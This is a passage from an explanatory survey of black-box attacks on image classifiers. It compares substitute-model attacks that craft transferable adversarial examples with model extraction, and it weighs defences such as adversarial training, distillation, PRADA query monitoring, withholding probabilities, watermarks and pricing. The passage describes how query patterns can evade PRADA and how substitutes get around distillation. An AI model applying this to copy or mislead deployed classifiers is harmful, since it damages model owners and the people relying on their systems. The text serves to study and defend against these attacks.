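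Experiments with the step size used to generate training images give stronger evidence that a substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its attacks transfer. Changing the step size changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3%. Yet raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the transfer rate at ε = 0.25 by about half, from 22.35% to 10.82%. At ε = 0.5, the same change lowered the transfer rate by only about three points, from 85.22% to 82.07%, so accuracy was more misleading at the smaller perturbation.

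### Recovering parameters

Papernot and colleagues also contrasted their work with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), which they said aimed to extract the exact value of every parameter. They reported that this attack needed 108,200 hard labels to recover a small network with 2,225 parameters, or about 49 labels per parameter. They had trained their own substitutes, which had more than 100,000 parameters, on 2,000 labels, or one label for every 50 parameters. They conceded that their method guaranteed less accuracy, but in the same sentence called it a "model extraction operation", so they did not strictly separate substitutes from extraction.

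The attack that Tramèr and colleagues describe does recover exact parameters for simple models. For a logistic regression with two classes, the probability p satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Each query gives one linear equation. The three-pixel classifier, for instance, gives its example picture a probability of 0.6225, and log(0.6225/0.3775) is 0.5, which is the picture's score. Three weights and a constant make four unknowns, so four well-chosen queries determine the whole model.

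But their stated goal was broader than exact recovery. They wanted a model that agrees with the target on nearly all of an input space of interest, and they measured agreement on test data and on random inputs. They note in a footnote that a copy can predict the correct classes better than the target and still match it poorly. For the small neural network, they trained a second network on the target's probabilities, which may not produce the same weights. With 11,125 queries, the second network matched the target on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.99% of random ones. The much larger number of queries that Papernot and colleagues quote is for a target that returns only labels.

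Both attacks used hard labels, so the number of labels they needed can be compared fairly in that respect, but they had different goals. A few thousand labels can train a deep substitute whose adversarial examples mislead the target most of the time, even though the substitute mislabels a good share of ordinary digits. Matching the target on more than 99% of all inputs is a far stricter requirement.

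For a simple target that returns probabilities, copying the model can take no more queries than copying its boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries, and the copy matched the target on every tested input. That model classified digits of only 64 pixels, but the same approach could in principle copy a classifier of 784-pixel digits with 785 queries. The logarithm of the ratio between any two class probabilities is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so 785 suitable queries determine all the weights and constants, provided that the service reports probabilities precisely enough. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train their smallest substitutes for Amazon's model, and they discarded the probabilities. An attacker who kept them might have obtained a complete copy with the same number of queries, and therefore a substitute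 whose adversarial examples all transferred.

Tramèr and colleagues also linked copying to attacking. They list three reasons to copy a model: to avoid fees, to learn about its training data, and to evade a model that detects spam or malware. One of their experiments shows that copying a model first can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Another group had found a way to reconstruct recognisable faces from a face classifier, using about 20,600 queries per person. Tramèr and colleagues copied the classifier with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. Attacking the original for each face would have taken around 800,000 queries.

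### How others classify the two attacks

Researchers classify the substitute method differently. Jagielski and colleagues, including Papernot, list it as extraction for fidelity. Juuti and colleagues call it a model extraction attack designed specifically to produce transferable adversarial examples, and they treat producing such examples and reproducing the target's predictions as separate goals of extraction, each with its own measure. Correia-Silva and colleagues use "copying" only for reproducing the target's predictions. The groups largely agree about what the method does, but they differ over whether to name an attack after its procedure or its purpose.

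NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), one of the two best-known official taxonomies, sorts attacks by what they damage. Evasion attacks damage the integrity of a model's answers, and NIST covers substitute models under them, as a way to make adversarial examples when access is limited. It places model extraction among privacy attacks because extraction discloses confidential information about the model. The two are therefore in separate chapters, but NIST also notes that extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". An attack that trains a second model on the target's labels and then uses it to mislead the target would belong in both chapters.

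NIST distinguishes degrees of copying less carefully. It describes a functionally equivalent model as one that differs from the original but performs similarly at the task, which is closer to task accuracy. The difference matters here because the copy that scored x₂ performed the task perfectly but was useless for attacking the target. A copy that is functionally equivalent in the strict sense is always of some use against a vulnerable target.

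*ATLAS* (2020, updated into 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, distinguishes two similar attacks by their purpose. In its entry *Train Proxy via Replication*, an attacker queries a private model and uses the answers as labels to train a model that mimics it. The attacker can then use this model to craft adversarial inputs. The entry *Extract AI Model* describes almost the same procedure, but gives the purpose as avoiding fees and stealing intellectual property.

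The parent categories differ more. According to MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, attackers may also train a stand-in on representative data or download a pretrained one, neither of which requires copying the target. Attackers who compute adversarial examples on public networks work this way. Extraction belongs to MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, next to attacks that reveal training data. The two categories still overlap, because MITRE defines exfiltration as theft either for the value of what the attacker takes or to prepare later operations. A model stolen in order to attack the original therefore fits both. It may not be possible to tell from the queries alone which category applies, since that depends on what the attacker does with the model afterwards.

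## Which defences stop which attack

An operator who sees only queries has to defend a classifier without knowing whether the sender wants to mislead it or build a copy to use in its place. Most defences work better against one goal than the other, which suggests that the goals are different. One defence may even help an attacker who wants to copy the model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training set, so it counters the last step of a substitute attack. Papernot and colleagues first tried it on Google's service, where they could not control the training and could only add a large batch of adversarial examples now and then. The resulting classifier misread 8.75% of ordinary digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the altered ones.

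They then trained a target on their own machine, using the fast gradient sign method to compute new adversarial examples after every batch. The table shows the share of altered digits that misled this target.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Attack computed on the target | Attack computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
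| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Doubling the training perturbation cut the transfer rate at ε = 0.3 from 38.54% to 1.31%. In the first two rows, an attacker with full knowledge of the target succeeded less often than one with only a substitute, which should not happen if the target is hard to mislead. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. Training on small perturbations had made the target's gradient a poor guide to its decision boundary, but the boundary was still close enough to cross, and the substitute's gradient pointed towards it.

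Adversarial training also works against much newer attacks. *RobustBlack* tests 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with changes of at most 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary classifier but 2.17% of the time against one trained with a simple form of adversarial training from 2020.

The main objection to adversarial training as a defence is that attackers can use adversarially trained substitutes too. In *RobustBlack*, using them raised attack success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points. *Defense That Attacks* finds a much larger effect with changes of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets classified 48.09% of the altered photographs correctly when the substitutes were ordinary models, but only 13.16% when the substitutes were adversarially trained. Ordinary targets did better against the adversarially trained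 substitutes, classifying 26.58% correctly. The comparison favours the attacker, though, because the substitutes and the adversarially trained targets were trained with the same adversarial procedure, which an outsider would have to guess.

Adversarial training does not reliably make a model harder to copy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, copied classifiers of house numbers by sending them ImageNet photographs and training the copies on the probabilities they returned. With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary target was 57.17% accurate, while copies of adversarially trained targets were between 59.36% and 65.39% accurate. The targets were all about 96% accurate. The gap in accuracy between the copies shrank with more queries, and at 50,000 the best copy of an adversarially trained target was 2.5 points more accurate than the copy of the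 ordinary one.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, found that the effect varied with the data. On pictures of clothing, agreement between copy and target rose from 92.4% to 96.2% as the training perturbation grew from 0.01 to 0.10. They conclude that adversarial training may make copying easier by making decision boundaries more predictable. Their CIFAR-10 results support this less well. Copies of four adversarially trained targets had 83.9%, 79.2%, 78.9% and 86.8% agreement, whereas the copy of an ordinary target in a separate experiment had 86.5%. The strongest adversarial training also cut the CIFAR-10 target's accuracy to about 63%, which would leave both customers and anyone who copied the model with a worse classifier.

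Khaled and colleagues also report that copies of adversarially trained targets resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did. If so, a thief who copies such a target gets a robust substitute, the type that worked best in *Defense That Attacks*. Khaled and colleagues did not test whether attacks computed on these copies would mislead the targets. Their explanation suggests that they computed the adversarial examples on the targets. If they did, the copies may have resisted partly because the examples transferred poorly.

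### Defensive distillation

An owner can also defend a model with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In defensive distillation, which Papernot and others had proposed earlier, the owner trains a first network, trains a second on the first one's probabilities, and deploys the second. During training, both networks divide their scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The deployed network skips this division, so its scores are very large and its probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

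The three-pixel classifier shows why this hides the gradient. Multiplying all its weights by 100 raises the example picture's score from 0.5 to 50. The probability of A is then so close to 1 that a computer at ordinary precision stores it as exactly 1. The slope of the cost comes out as zero for every pixel, so the fast gradient sign method changes nothing. But the decision boundary has not moved, so the picture (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) still gets the label B.

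An attacker can get around defensive distillation by computing gradients on a substitute. Distillation in effect multiplies the target's logits, which makes its gradients too small to use but leaves its hard labels unchanged. The attacker can train a substitute on those labels, and because the substitute is not distilled, its gradients remain usable. Papernot and colleagues tested distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The defence blocked the fast gradient sign method when they computed the attack on the target, but attacks computed on a substitute succeeded at every temperature.

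Defensive distillation failed against substitute-model attacks because it protected the target's gradient, which the attacker didn't need. It should not stop someone from stealing the model either, because a copy can be trained on hard labels without that gradient.

### Monitoring the queries

An operator can also look for signs of an attack while the attacker is still training the second model. PRADA, designed by Juuti and colleagues, does this by measuring the distances between the images each client sends. For each new image, it records the Euclidean distance to the nearest earlier image with the same label. To save memory, it compares new images with only a selection of the earlier ones. For ordinary images, the recorded distances tend to form a bell curve.

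The original substitute method disrupts this pattern because it makes each new image by adding a fixed step to an old one. If all 784 pixels of a digit move by 0.1, the distance is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, whatever the digit. The distance is somewhat smaller when some pixels reach the end of their range, but many distances are still close enough together to produce a spike in the curve.

PRADA measures the departure from a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

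W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower otherwise. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and raises an alarm if W is below a threshold.

On digits, with a threshold of 0.96, the alarm came after 120 queries, just after the attacker moved from the 100 seeds to altered images. On traffic signs, with 430 seeds and a threshold of 0.90, it came after 430 queries. The false alarm rate was zero on digits and 0.6% on signs. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the operator could then block the client or return the second or third most probable class, so that the attacker wrongly believes an image has crossed a class boundary.

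Even an early alarm comes after the attacker has labels for the real images, and those labels alone can be enough for some adversarial examples to transfer. PRADA also missed the attack that had produced the best substitute for traffic signs when its threshold was 0.87 or 0.90. This attack changed images in steps towards random classes, and the steps were large enough that the distances between images resembled those between real photographs. PRADA caught the attack at 0.94, but at that threshold it would also raise many false alarms for a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

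Copying with ordinary photographs is harder for PRADA to recognise. The thief takes each picture from an existing collection instead of deriving it from the previous one, so there are no fixed steps to produce a spike. *D-ADD* scores how well PRADA separates thieves from customers, with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The score was 63.04% when the thief sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, and 41.80% when the thief sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

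PRADA sometimes works in this situation. It scored 97.50% when the thief sent indoor scenes to a flower classifier. In the CIFAR-10 test, replacing the customers' images with photographs of the same classes from another collection raised the score from 41.80% to 91.26%, although the thief's images still came from the same source. PRADA's performance therefore depends on the customers' images as well as the thief's.

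Newer tests with generated queries also give mixed results. In *FlowGuard* (2026), PRADA flagged 84.0% of the queries from Kariyappa and colleagues' data-free attack when they all came from one client, with no false alarms, but it flagged none in the comparison's other setting. *DiMEx* (2026) describes an attack whose generated queries resemble natural images. PRADA reduced the attack's success rate only from 84.9% to 61.2%, while a detector that also tracks how the queries change over time reduced it to 21.6%. An attacker who knows how a detector works can generally evade it by sending more queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that evading PRADA takes 300% to 1,000% more.

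*D-ADD* also proposes a detector for copying attempts. It compares a client's last 16 or 32 images with the target's training data, class by class, using the target's internal features. If the two differ too much, the service returns random labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on unrelated photographs from 87.11% to 12.42%, and that of a copy trained on generated images and hard labels from 89.01% to 10.24%. The target's accuracy stayed at 94.27%.

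This detector assumes that customers' images resemble the training data more than a thief's do. It therefore suits defence against copying with out-of-domain images, where PRADA is weakest, but it would not distinguish an attacker with enough in-domain images from a customer. *D-ADD* does not test the detector against the original substitute method, on the grounds that its second models are poor copies, so the detector's effect on transfer is unknown.

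### Withholding or altering probabilities

A service can defend itself by returning only the predicted class (the hard label), without probabilities. This hinders adversarial examples more than copying. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities helped adversarial examples transfer to the target model but hardly improved the copy's agreement with it. The effect on transfer is modest, though, and the original substitute method needs only hard labels.

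Withholding probabilities blocks some ways of copying a model, including Tramèr and colleagues' exact recovery of a logistic regression and Truong and colleagues' method of training a generator. But a thief can switch to an attack that needs only hard labels. Without a defence, the two data-free attacks in *D-ADD* produced CIFAR-10 copies with 91.12% accuracy from probabilities and 89.01% from hard labels. Because the attacks differ, the gap doesn't measure how much probabilities help, but the results show that a copy made from hard labels can be nearly as accurate.

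Other services return slightly altered probabilities but leave the most probable class unchanged, so customers still get the right label. *D-ADD* points out that this gives almost no protection against copying from hard labels, because the thief can keep the top class and discard the altered numbers. An attacker training a substitute can do the same.

A related defence, MeCo, randomises the images before the target classifies them. Against a data-free attack on a digit classifier that returned probabilities, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 98.85% to 79.98%. It did not lower the copy's accuracy in a hard-label attack, where the copy was 97.95% accurate without the defence and 98.39% with it. MeCo did somewhat better against the hard-label attack on CIFAR-10, reducing the copy's accuracy from 89.01% to 80.51%, but a copy that accurate could still be useful to a thief.

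### Watermarks and ownership tests

Some defences help an owner prove that a copy exists. Khaled and colleagues describe one type of watermarking in which the service deliberately changes its answers to a small share of each client's queries, for example 0.5% or less. A model trained on these answers may memorise the changes. The owner records the changed answers and later sends the same images to a suspected copy. If it returns many of the same errors, the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

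If a watermark changes 0.5% of a model's answers, a thief who sends a million images receives up to 5,000 changed answers, while an attacker who trains a substitute with 6,400 queries receives about 32. Those 32 could still be enough to identify the substitute, but the owner would have to query it. A reseller has to make the copy available to customers, whereas an attacker can keep a substitute private and send only the altered pictures, so watermarks do not prevent adversarial examples.

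Fingerprinting is another ownership test. The owner leaves the target unchanged and looks for features that a copy would share with it but an independently trained model would not. Waheed and colleagues mention decision boundaries and transferable adversarial examples as possible fingerprints. To test for transfer, the owner checks whether adversarial examples for the original also mislead the suspected copy. Substitute attacks rely on the same transfer, which the owner uses here as evidence of theft.

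Ownership tests can conflict with defences against adversarial examples. According to Waheed and colleagues, earlier work found that fingerprints based on decision boundaries fail when the model has undergone adversarial training, and they expect fingerprints based on adversarial examples to work less well too. *RADEP* (2025) combines adversarial training with ownership tests, but its tests use watermarks and backdoor triggers, which are inputs that make a model give a prearranged answer. It also detects suspicious queries and alters the answers to them, so its protection against copying does not depend on identifying the thief afterwards.

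### Raising the price

Correia-Silva and colleagues estimated how much a service would have to charge to make copying its model unprofitable. They divided the cost of having people label the original training set by the number of queries needed to make a copy. For a classifier of facial expressions that takes a million queries to copy, the break-even price is $1.90 per 1,000 images, almost twice what Microsoft charged. If 500,000 queries are enough, the break-even price doubles to $3.80.

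The last column of the table, which follows from their figures, shows what people would charge to label 1,000 images.

| Task | Cost of labelling the training set | Queries for a copy | Break-even price per 1,000 images | Human labelling per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | $45,075 | 500,000 | $90.15 | $25.28 |
| Handwritten digits | $2,000 | 100,000 | $20.00 | $33.33 |
| Traffic signs | $1,120 | 100,000 | $11.20 | $35.25 |
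| Facial expressions | $1,900 | 500,000 | $3.80 | $34.15 |
| Pedestrians | $840 | 500,000 | $1.68 | $35.71 |

For human actions, the service would have to charge more than three times what people would charge for the same work, and few customers would pay that. The other prices are low enough for a viable business, but they would have to rise as copying becomes more efficient. In *D-ADD*, 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 were enough to produce the 87.11% accurate copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. At $1.00 per 1,000 images, those queries would cost $50.

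These estimates are also low because they leave out the cost of collecting the images and training the original model. A thief who would otherwise have to pay for those would accept a higher price.

Pricing is a much weaker defence against substitutes. At the break-even price for digits, $20 per 1,000 queries, the 6,400 queries that Papernot and colleagues used would cost $128, and their 800-query attacks on Amazon and Google would cost $16 each. The attacker pays once and can then alter any number of pictures. The same price would be a bigger burden on an attacker who has to query the target again for each picture, since at the 671 queries per digit that Zhou and colleagues measured, every digit would cost about $13.

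### The defences side by side

| Defence | Effect on adversarial examples from a substitute | Effect on copying | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Large reduction in transfer | No consistent protection, and sometimes easier copying | Adversarially trained substitutes recover some of the transfer |
| Defensive distillation | None in Papernot and colleagues' tests | None expected | The substitute has its own gradient |
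| PRADA | Early alarm for the original method | Unreliable when queries are natural images | Its accuracy depends on what customers send |
| Comparing queries with the training data | Not tested | Strong against unrelated or generated images | In-domain queries look like a customer's |
| Withholding probabilities | Some reduction in transfer | Little effect on copies trained from hard labels | Both attacks can work from hard labels |
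| Altering probabilities | None if the attacker uses only the top class | Little if the thief uses only the top class | The top class has to stay correct for customers |
| Watermarks and ownership tests | None | Can expose a copy in use | They work only after the theft |
| Higher prices | Little, because a few thousand queries suffice | Can make copying unprofitable | Honest customers pay more too |
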